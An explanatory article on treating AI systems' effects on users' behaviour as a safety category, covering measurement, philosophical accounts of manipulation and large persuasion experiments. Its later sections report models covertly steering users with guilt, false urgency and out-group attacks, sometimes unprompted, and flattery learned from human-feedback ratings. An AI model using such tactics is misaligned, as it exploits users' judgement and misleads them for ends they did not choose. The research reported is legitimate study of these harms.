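# Effects of AI systems on users' behaviour as a safety category

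## What behavioural effects are and what a safety category does

A behavioural effect of an AI system is a difference between what people do after using the system and what the same people would have done without it. Such effects can be welcome (a student with an AI tutor reads more) or unwelcome (a lonely user stops calling friends). Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether these effects should be a separate safety category alongside the established categories of accuracy, bias and security. The question has become more important as chatbots have spread. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 700 million people were using OpenAI's ChatGPT every week, up from 200 million a year earlier, and tens of millions reported using AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner.

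In an invented example, a man starts using a chatbot in January to plan his week. Its answers are true, it treats people of every group alike, and no attacker has broken into it. In February he begins asking it whether to accept invitations, and it replies that he sounds tired and that an evening at home is a reasonable choice. In March he asks it what to cook, how to word a message to his sister and whether he is right to be annoyed with a colleague. By the end of the month, though no single reply has been wrong, he sees his friends once a fortnight instead of twice a week and no longer decides anything alone.

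*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in real use, where someone who talks to an AI companion daily for weeks or months may come to feel and decide differently, even though every reply would pass a standard safety evaluation. The paper cites lawsuits against major developers and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots.

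### What a category adds to a list

A responsible-AI framework is a document that lists the properties an AI system should have, or the risks it should avoid, with guidance on checking them. One well-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Its chapter on criteria, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should be valid and reliable (it does the job its makers intended, and keeps doing it); safe; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias under control. Organisations work towards these through four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, which roughly mean setting rules and roles, finding the risks, testing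 for them and acting on the results. In December 2026, NIST released a draft second version called the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework (NIST, 2026). *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft leaves the overall structure unchanged.

An accuracy test compares a system's outputs with true or accepted values, such as by counting false alarms and misses on a representative set of cases. A bias test looks for systematic differences in how a system treats people or groups. A security test checks whether an attacker can corrupt the system, steal from it or use it without permission. The man's chatbot passes all three. It is harder to say whether it counts as safe, because the definition NIST borrows concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment, and his case involves no obvious danger.

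A safety category in the full sense has a definition clear enough for two people to agree on whether a case belongs in it. It also has a test, a person or team responsible for the result, a threshold that separates a pass from a failure, and a consequence for systems that fail. A risk can appear on a list without having any of these. Many software companies treat security as a full category. Staff know what counts as a breach, specialists try to cause one, and a named officer receives their findings. A severity score separates tolerable flaws from the rest, and a bad enough flaw delays the release.

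NIST's framework supplies only some of these parts. A companion chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), calls for organisations to assign roles and responsibilities, and to halt development and deployment of a system with unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks. It does not set how much risk is acceptable, and the choice of metrics and threshold values also rests on human judgement. The seven characteristics are therefore closer to headings than to working categories, which each organisation still has to build.

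*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, describes how an organisation can address one behavioural effect, manipulation. The organisation writes context-specific criteria that separate legitimate influence from manipulation, and monitors conversations against them. It also logs interactions where manipulation may occur, prevents personalisation that exploits a user's vulnerabilities, and collects complaints from users who feel manipulated. The framework assigns each task to the organisation, the technical side or both. Someone who finds a manipulative exchange therefore knows which criterion it breaks and who should respond.

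Reports classify behavioural effects differently when those effects have no settled category. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), which sorts risks reported by chatbot users, puts emotional over-reliance under "safe", alongside dangerous advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a separate heading for risks to human autonomy. This inconsistency would matter little if everyone measured the effects anyway, but a category without a test produces no measurements. NIST points out that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low.

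### Harm and risk

NIST uses "harm" to mean a negative impact on a person, a group, an organisation, a society or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, in the simplest version by multiplying the two.

Suppose a chatbot makes one user in five slightly worse at spelling, and leads one in ten thousand to break off contact with their family. These rates are invented, but at 700 million weekly users, one in ten thousand is 70,000 people. A developer of a mass product therefore cannot dismiss an effect just because almost no user experiences it. A safety category also has to record more than the number of users affected, because by that measure alone the spelling loss would rank above the family breaks, even though it is far less serious.

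### The counterfactual difference

To say that a system changed someone's behaviour is to make a claim about two courses of events, one of which did not happen. For a group of people and some measured behaviour Y, the effect is:

**Effect on Y = average of Y with use − average of Y without use**

Both averages are for the same people over the same period, so only one can be observed. Statisticians call the other a counterfactual, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from estimating it.

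Measuring people before and after they start using a system can misstate its effect, because their behaviour may also change for other reasons. Suppose a group of students spend five evenings a week with friends in September, when they begin using a chatbot, and three in December. The before-and-after comparison gives a loss of two evenings. Now suppose a researcher had randomly chosen half of the students in September to go without the chatbot. That half also started at five evenings but dropped to 3.5, because exams and dark weather kept them in. The effect of the chatbot is 3 − 3.5, a loss of half an evening, so the before-and-after comparison exaggerated it fourfold.

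A before-and-after comparison can also understate the chatbot's effect. People who have just moved to a new city see friends one evening a week when they arrive. After three months with the chatbot they still see friends one evening a week, so the comparison shows no change. But by then, newcomers without the chatbot see friends three evenings a week. The chatbot's users therefore spend two fewer evenings a week with friends than they would have without it, four times the loss among the students.

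| Invented example (evenings with friends per week) | At the start | Three months later, with use | Three months later, without use | Before-and-after change | Behavioural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students before exams | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Newcomers to a city | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

Comparing users with non-users does not solve this on its own, because people choose whether to use a chatbot. If lonely people choose it more often, users will have fewer evenings out than non-users even if the chatbot changes nothing. The coin toss works because who someone is no longer affects whether they use the system. Where a coin toss is impossible, researchers have to adjust for differences between the groups, and they can only adjust for those they know about and have measured.

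The effect on a single person can never be observed, because nobody can see how that person would have behaved without the chatbot. Perhaps the friends of the man in the opening case had small children that winter, or he was already withdrawing when he started using the chatbot. His story is consistent with a large behavioural effect or with none. This limits what lawsuits and press reports can establish about causes, however badly the person fared.

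Opposite effects on different users can cancel out in an average. If a chatbot leads half its users to go out one more evening a week and the other half to stay in one more, the average effect is zero. Ibrahim and colleagues criticise current evaluations for assuming a "universal" user, when people differ in expertise, background and state of mind and models adapt to each user. A test of behavioural effects therefore needs results for groups such as newcomers, teenagers and people in distress, as well as the overall figure.

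"Without use" also needs a definition. It could mean no AI at all, a search engine, a conversation with a friend, or a more reserved version of the same chatbot, and the measured effect will differ for each. A school considering a ban needs to compare use with no AI, while a developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to compare those versions.

### Effects, model behaviour, misuse and harm

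In AI companies, "behaviour" usually refers to what the model does, such as flattering a user. If the user then grows surer of a mistaken opinion, that is an effect. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a causal chain that runs from the model's properties, through what it does in conversation, to what users perceive, decide and do. Any link can fail. Flattery may not influence a sceptical user, and a model with no harmful behaviours may still weaken a user's own judgement simply by being available at any hour.

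The same paper distinguishes misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to hurt others, as in planning a biological attack, from harm through ordinary use, as when someone leans on an empathetic chatbot and puts off seeing a professional. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues make a similar distinction in their long study of AI assistants. The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), places malicious use in one area and emotional dependence, material dependence and undue trust in another, which covers the relationship between assistant and user. The two kinds of harm need different remedies, because refusing dangerous requests is a natural defence against misuse but does not protect someone who comes to harm through ordinary requests, such as asking what to cook.

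Ibrahim and colleagues add a third scenario, in which a manager trusts a biased model and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. The word "user" tends to obscure cases like this, where the person harmed is the applicant and not the manager whose behaviour changed.

A behavioural effect need not harm anyone. NIST allows for impacts that are positive, negative or both, and the definition of a behavioural effect likewise includes differences in conduct regardless of whether they are good or bad.

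### Four ordinary technologies

Everyday tools show how much this definition takes in.

Satellite navigation changes behaviour while it is on, since the driver takes the turns it announces. It may also leave the driver less able to find the way when it is off, which is the more interesting possibility. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) cites studies that associate GPS use with poorer spatial memory. It treats them as evidence of dependence in decision-making, the best-supported of the five possible long-term effects it discusses. The association doesn't show which came first, as people with a weak sense of direction have more reason to buy the device. If the effect is real, the driver loses an ability, and whether that loss is a harm depends on how often the driver will need the ability again.

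A spellchecker's effect is harder to judge, because whether it counts as negative or positive depends on which outcome is chosen. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, mention a student with dyslexia who asked how far people still need to learn spelling when software can correct it. The tool may have a negative effect on the student's unaided spelling but a positive one on how much the student writes, or dares to write.

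An exercise-coaching app that urges users to walk more is designed to produce a behavioural effect, and it fails if they walk no further than they would have without it. An increase in walking does not by itself show that the app worked, because people who download such an app in January have often just resolved to exercise, and many would have walked more anyway. The same extra half-hour of walking that helps most users could injure someone with a damaged knee or feed a compulsion to lose weight.

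A language tutor likewise aims to change what its user can do. In the closest evidence that Al-Refai and colleagues report, Indonesian high-school students who practised on ReadTheory, an AI platform that matches texts to each reader's level, understood what they read better than a control group did. The control group provides the comparison needed to identify a behavioural effect, and here the effect is beneficial. A tutor that supplied the answers might look equally successful while the learner was using it, so the test has to come after the learner stops using it.

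All four tools fall under the definition, but few people would want to restrict any of them. A safety category that covered every behavioural effect would be useless because it would flag even the coach, which does what it is meant to do. A workable category has to pick out a subset of effects by the harm done, the means of influence (as with manipulation) or the user's loss of control (as with dependence). The definition alone only establishes what someone has to show before arguing about harm.

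### Output tests and outcome tests

An output test scores what an AI system says or does, while an outcome test measures what happens to the people who use it. Almost every familiar AI benchmark is an output test, including those for mathematics, toxic language and refusals of dangerous requests. The MIT AI Risk Repository credits Gabriel and colleagues with the term "evaluation gap" for the way existing approaches examine the model and neglect the people and institutions around it.

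*Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what interacting with it does to the user. It describes three replies that are technically correct but still do harm. One affirms a user's one-sided account of a quarrel and hardens it. Another answers an open management question so fluently that the user stops looking for other views. The last responds to a painful confession with accurate facts in the wrong tone, and leaves the person more distressed or less likely to seek help. The paper is conceptual and offers no new data, so these examples illustrate how a correct answer could do harm but do not show how often it does.

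Testing one reply at a time can miss harmful behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues describe compositional behaviour, where each reply looks benign and only the repetition is worrying, and emergent behaviour, where the problem appears only after several turns. For example, "An evening at home is a reasonable choice" is good advice once, but worrying as the answer to every invitation for two months. Longer test conversations can catch this, and developers can run them cheaply with a second model playing the user. Even long tests with a simulated user are still output tests, though, because they don't affect a real person's life. Similarly, a score for manipulative wording cannot establish that the wording influenced anyone.

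Outcome tests can measure quite mundane things. The metrics that Ibrahim and colleagues collect include the time between a user's queries, whether people donate money when the AI suggests it, whether they disclose personal information when it asks, and questionnaires such as a scale for regret about decisions.

A recent example is *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), which gave 120 people twelve tasks each, with replies from a language model that were either neutral or deliberately manipulative, for example by invoking expert authority or creating false urgency. A combined score from 0 to 1 measured how far participants complied, misplaced their trust and reacted emotionally. It averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral replies, a difference of 0.36. The study followed up with participants after a day and after a week. At one week, its index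 of persistence was 0.61 for appeals to authority and 0.32 for neutral replies, so only the difference of 0.29 could be attributed to the manipulation.

Even that figure should be treated with caution. Every participant saw both manipulative and neutral replies, so a change that lasts a week is hard to attribute to either kind, and the index comes from a mathematical model of recovery. The participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities. Most importantly, the researchers had optimised the manipulative replies for that purpose. The study is decent evidence that manipulative text can change what people do in the short run. It does not show how an ordinary chatbot affects an ordinary user over three months, and it compared two kinds of AI reply, with no group that went without AI.

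Outcome tests are also slow and ethically difficult, since researchers should not assign a distressed teenager to a chatbot they suspect of making distress worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names such ethical concerns as one obstacle to studying manipulation in realistic settings. For these reasons, the two kinds of test work best together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using experiments on people to find out which patterns in a model's replies lead to which effects, then checking new models for those patterns with quick output tests. Economides and colleagues would instead start with expert ratings and AI judges before release, then validate them with data on real users. Either way, an output test for behavioural effects is useful only if there is evidence that its score predicts something about people, because otherwise it measures only the style of the model's replies.

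### How effects build up

The man in the opening case changed through hundreds of small exchanges, and he presumably used other software too. Šucha argues that regulators who assess one system at a time will miss effects that accumulate across many, much as early pollution rules treated each chemical separately. He describes a person's exposure using five dimensions: how often they use AI systems, for how long, how strongly the systems shape their thinking, how many different systems they use, and at what age. He then distinguishes three ways exposures could combine.

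In the additive pattern the total is the sum of the parts. If a companion chatbot costs its user half an evening with friends each week, and a personalised video feed costs another half, the two together cost one. In the synergistic pattern they reinforce each other, and the total comes to more than the sum. The feed might fill the evenings that the chatbot has emptied, so that the user loses two. In the threshold pattern nothing measurable happens until exposure passes a critical level, and then behaviour shifts sharply: no loss at half an hour a day or at an hour, say, and two evenings gone at ninety minutes. (The numbers are again invented.)

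Šucha offers these patterns as hypotheses to test, and the evidence so far does not favour one over another. Much of the research the paper draws on concerns smartphones and social media, is correlational and finds small effects. Large preregistered studies of digital technology and adolescent wellbeing, for instance, report associations too small to matter clinically on their own. Šucha concedes that the comparison with pollution has limits, mainly because people choose and interpret what they do with software but do not choose the lead in their water. The hypothesis about attention would, according to the paper, lose support if long-term studies found no changes beyond the traits people started with, or found that the changes were fully reversible. Šucha also proposes starting with up to three years of baseline monitoring, and accepts that the case for intensive regulation weakens if no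 association appears.

The patterns matter for the design of tests because each one can make a different shortcut misleading. If effects are additive, testing products separately is enough, as long as the results are added together. If there is a threshold, a two-week trial of light use can accurately find no effect, even though the product does real damage to its heaviest users. If effects are synergistic, the makers of the chatbot and of the video feed could each run a careful trial on people who use only their product and find a loss of half an evening. Neither trial would measure the two evenings lost by a person who uses both.

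## Manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. If the chatbot in the opening case caused the man to see less of his friends, it influenced him, but it manipulated him only if it did so in this way. Philosophers disagree about how to make this definition precise, and the definition chosen determines whether a tester should look for a hidden aim, a motive built into the training, or damage to the user.

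### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and deception

A company that wants a customer to renew a subscription can try to influence them in several ways. Reminding the customer what they used the service for last year is rational persuasion, because it offers reasons they can weigh. Locking their files until they pay is coercion, because it leaves them only one sensible option. Ticking the renewal box in advance is a nudge, because it changes how the choice is laid out without removing any options. Falsely announcing that the price will double tomorrow is deception. The company could also work out from the customer's messages when they feel loneliest and send a truthful offer at that hour. Most people would call this manipulation, although the offer contains no lie and the customer can still refuse.

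In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the target notices the influence. They observe that persuasion is almost always acceptable and coercion almost never is, but that the target of either usually knows what is happening. They class deception as a kind of manipulation because planting a false belief can steer people without their noticing. Some nudges are manipulative and others are not. A nutrition label informs shoppers, whereas a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level relies on diners not thinking about its placement. Susser and colleagues consider the cafeteria plausibly manipulative, though they allow that its benefits might justify it.

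*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, and treats manipulation as its harmful subset. Most experiments on "AI persuasion" use the word this way, so a large effect in one of them does not by itself show manipulation.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. These weaknesses include biases most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal circumstances, such as debt or a recent bereavement. An influence is covert if its target is unaware of it and could not easily find out. Susser and colleagues consider covertness important because people can take a known influence into account when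 deciding.

Some manipulation is done openly, which is the obvious difficulty for defining manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that include continual nagging and threatening to sulk or withdraw one's friendship. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation. That reply is not convincing for nagging, which is always done openly. *Interpersonal Manipulation* goes further and counts hidden influence among the accounts that counterexamples have severely weakened. It also rejects a popular alternative that defines manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make people violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion.

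Critics also disagree about why hidden influence is wrong. Susser and colleagues argue that its deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for one's own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence for it. If the reply is right, counting manipulative messages cannot show how much autonomy users have lost.

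The hidden-influence and trickery accounts of manipulation are both hard to apply when the influencer is a machine. Susser and colleagues wrote about advertisers and political campaigns, where a person chose the tactic, but a chatbot may use a tactic that nobody chose. The trickery account is even harder to apply because it requires a manipulator with opinions about what people ought to believe or feel. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses the philosopher Robert Noggle's influential version, which depends on what the influencer intends.

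A lawyer might answer that the intention can come from somewhere else. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists four possible sources: the designers' aims, the purpose of the product, the user's aims, and the foreseeable effects of the system. The last resembles negligence. It depends on what a careful developer would have expected, which an outsider has a better chance of determining than what anyone meant.

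### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) start with the difficult case of a system that manipulates people although its designers never meant it to. They describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation could draw on, and the problems with each, but do not propose a single definition.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. A video recommender trained to maximise viewing time has an incentive to steer people into a long series, because viewers who have watched six episodes tend to carry on. But the system may never learn to do this, so the incentive does not prove that it manipulates users. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a language model can learn manipulative phrasing from the novels and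 web pages it is trained on.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies nothing about minds and is meant to distinguish a fluke from a pattern. In one formal version they describe, a system intended an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and had no alternative with a higher expected payoff according to its own world model and goals. To apply this version, a tester has to know the system's goals and world model, which are not written down anywhere in a language model. Carroll and colleagues also discuss an external test, in which the tester changes the consequences of a behaviour and sees whether the system adapts. For example, a tester could check whether further training would make emotional farewells disappear if they stopped bringing users back.

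Covertness, the third dimension, is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Almost nobody understands how a chatbot works, so a definition has to specify which kind of ignorance counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and accept it are being persuaded, while those who know about it and do not accept it are being coerced. This seems too simple, because a person can resent being nagged without losing any options. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is more cautious, treating covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

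Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual definition of harm, in which an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. This definition uses the same comparison as the definition of a behavioural effect, but adds a judgement of better or worse. They concede that this judgement will be politically contentious in realistic cases, such as a news feed that shifts its readers' views.

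For a safety category, defining manipulation along several dimensions has a clear advantage over defining it as hidden influence. A tester can examine training incentives, look for systematic patterns and measure effects on users without first deciding whether a machine can intend anything, but someone still has to choose which dimensions to require and how much of each.

### Four hard cases

A user tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will miss her. She can see the reply, so on the hidden-influence account it is manipulative only if something else is hidden, for instance that the company favours such replies because they delay departures. Applying Carroll and colleagues' dimensions also requires facts beyond the reply itself. If time spent chatting counted towards the training reward, the chatbot had an incentive to delay departures, and a tester can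 check whether it turns emotional mainly when people try to leave. Deciding whether the reply is manipulative therefore requires training records that only the developer has, as well as the transcript.

A true but one-sided argument is harder to catch than a false one, because every sentence in it would pass a fact-check. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop you boarding a plane by telling you about recent, real crashes. Barristers also select their facts, but this isn't usually considered manipulative because everyone in court knows whose side they are on. Whether the same text is manipulative therefore depends on the speaker's apparent role. It is ordinary advocacy when it comes from a chatbot labelled as a campaign's advocate, but when readers take an assistant to be neutral, the selection is hidden and they have no reason to look for the other side.

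A stop-smoking coach has good reason to appeal to fear, even though most lists of manipulative tactics include it, among them the Stanford Encyclopedia's. Carroll and colleagues note that graphic warnings about smoking are not clearly manipulative even when they contain nothing new to smokers. Akbulut and colleagues offer a workable test, which counts an appeal to fear as manipulative if it exaggerates a real danger or invents one. By this test, a coach can describe lung disease accurately without being manipulative, but telling a light smoker he will be dead within a year is manipulation. The smoker has also asked for help, and people can meaningfully consent to influence, although signing up to quit is not consent to every tactic.

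The accounts differ most on flattery. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of replies that people rate highly. If raters like praise, the model learns to praise, even if nobody decided that it should. Taken literally, the hidden-influence account does not count this as manipulation, because nobody intended it, at least until the developer notices the pattern and leaves it in place. On Carroll and colleagues' dimensions, the incentive is clear, the pattern is systematic, and users may mistake a by-product of ratings for an honest assessment. A category that required human intent would exclude this fault, even though it is built into every copy of the model. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the confident tone of wrong answers may have a similar origin, because it fooled raters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,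 Clare et al., 2026) also warns that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have run the most thorough test of manipulation as distinct from persuasion in general. They distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs even if the attempt changes nothing, because trying to manipulate people is disrespectful of their ability to think a matter through. The researchers measure it by *propensity*, the rate at which a model uses manipulative tactics. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt works and leaves people believing or doing something against their own interest. They measure it by *efficacy*, the rate at which people change their beliefs or conduct. The EU's ban on manipulative systems, by comparison, requires significant harm or the likelihood of it.

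The 10,101 participants, recruited through crowd-working platforms, were 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. There were nine studies, with one on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each country. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public-policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal such as farm-subsidy reform. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum (1,000 dollars in the US) between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

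The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions:

- **Non-AI baseline:** participants turned over cards with short written arguments that favoured one option.
- **Non-explicit steering:** participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. Its instructions did not mention manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive or invent facts.
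- **Explicit steering:** the set-up was the same, but the instructions told the model to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again. Those who started on the side the model or cards argued for, or exactly in the middle, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards that side's extreme. Those who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Two tasks then tested participants' behaviour. One asked them to commit in principle, for example by signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser. The other let them donate or invest their own bonus money, or give it up for a trial of the supplement. The charities and products were fictitious, which the researchers revealed at the end.

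The percentages below follow from the published counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
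| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: preference flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

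Akbulut and colleagues express these differences as odds ratios. Under explicit steering in finance, 316 people strengthened their preference and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. With the cards, the odds were 99 to 489, or 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76, the largest effect in the study.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the baseline cards, but the health cards, which the researchers presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. They strengthened the preferences of 58% of participants, compared with 17% for the finance cards. In absolute terms, explicit steering strengthened the preferences of more participants in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge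 that the baselines may explain part of the gap. The model's safeguards on medical topics may also have contributed, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there.

Comparing a conversation with a set of cards also mixes the effect of manipulation with the effect of having someone to talk to. The comparison between the two kinds of steering is cleaner, because the model argued for one side in both and only the tactics in its instructions differed. Explicit steering was significantly better at strengthening preferences in finance and health, and at flipping them in health. The two kinds did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs about policy or on any of the six measures of conduct. The result on conduct is the study's most important for anyone who wants to regulate manipulative tactics, and it is fairly reassuring, at least for small stakes and a single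 conversation.

Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and encouraging people to doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so the model sometimes manipulated without being instructed to. Explicit steering made manipulative replies more than three times as common but flipped only slightly more opinions (49% against 46%). Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to shift people's opinions in the model's direction, whereas those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media were more likely to. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and a model may well appeal to guilt because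 the user is already resisting.

The propensity figures depend on the automated judge, which was right on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set the researchers had filled with borderline ones. Agreement between human experts and lay raters was also poor. If people cannot agree on what an appeal to guilt looks like, a threshold such as "under 5% of replies" would be hard to enforce.

Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to commit themselves or their money. A developer that tested only in Britain would have missed these differences.

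### The large persuasion experiments

Other researchers have measured persuasion in the broad sense, with many more people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Both groups rated their agreement with a statement out of 100, and the effect is the difference between the groups in percentage points.

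The conditions moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. In two direct comparisons, conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Personalisation added less than half a point, although it is the feature that worries many commentators most. Better instructions and training aimed at persuasion had larger effects. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

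Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. In the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, which shifted opinions by 15.9 points, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

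The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion after they accounted for the total number of claims. The errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims. An accuracy test would therefore catch the errors, but correcting them might leave the model just as persuasive.

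*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments comparing AI with skilled humans, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still trailed by 4.1 points after coaching from the same AI. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human.

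The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation. The slowed-down version made about 12. Participants were also poor at telling true claims from false ones. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

These findings make it harder to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues hold that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. A rapid stream of facts resembles rational persuasion, but nobody can scrutinise a new claim every 23 seconds. The eight tactics in the DeepMind study do not include overwhelming people with plausible statements, so a tester who searched for guilt and false urgency would pass a model that did this.

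### From belief to conduct

Most of this research measures what people say they believe, not what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both in 14,779 UK adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The researchers instructed the models to conceal that they were trying to persuade, so on the hidden-influence account, these experiments are closer to manipulation than their title suggests.

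The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first study and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second. A correlation of 0 would mean that the effects were unrelated, and 1 that they rose together perfectly.

Those figures are not conclusive. With so few data points, the first study is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the second with an even wider range. All eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points, which makes any relationship hard to detect. The correlations also compare strategies rather than people, so they don't show whether someone whose mind changes is more likely to sign.

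Other results from the same experiments are stronger evidence that attitudes are a poor guide to action. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the worst of the eight methods at producing signatures. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced more signatures, as did leading them through a series of small commitments. Attitudes also shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among those who did. A test that recorded only changes of opinion would miss the supporters who were led to sign.

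A change in stated belief is at best weak evidence that behaviour has changed, and its size is a poor guide to how much. In the DeepMind figures for finance, the share of preferences flipped was 30 percentage points higher with explicit steering than with the cards, but the share of people who invested their bonus was only 10 points higher. In health, explicit steering flipped 9 points more preferences and had no detectable effect on behaviour.

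People's behaviour can still change substantially. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The AI was told to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy tested in the petition experiments.

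About four and a half months later, neither effect on donations was detectable when participants made a new decision. The effects on opinions also faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The remaining 1.9-point effect is small, but it came from conversations that typically lasted 15 minutes.

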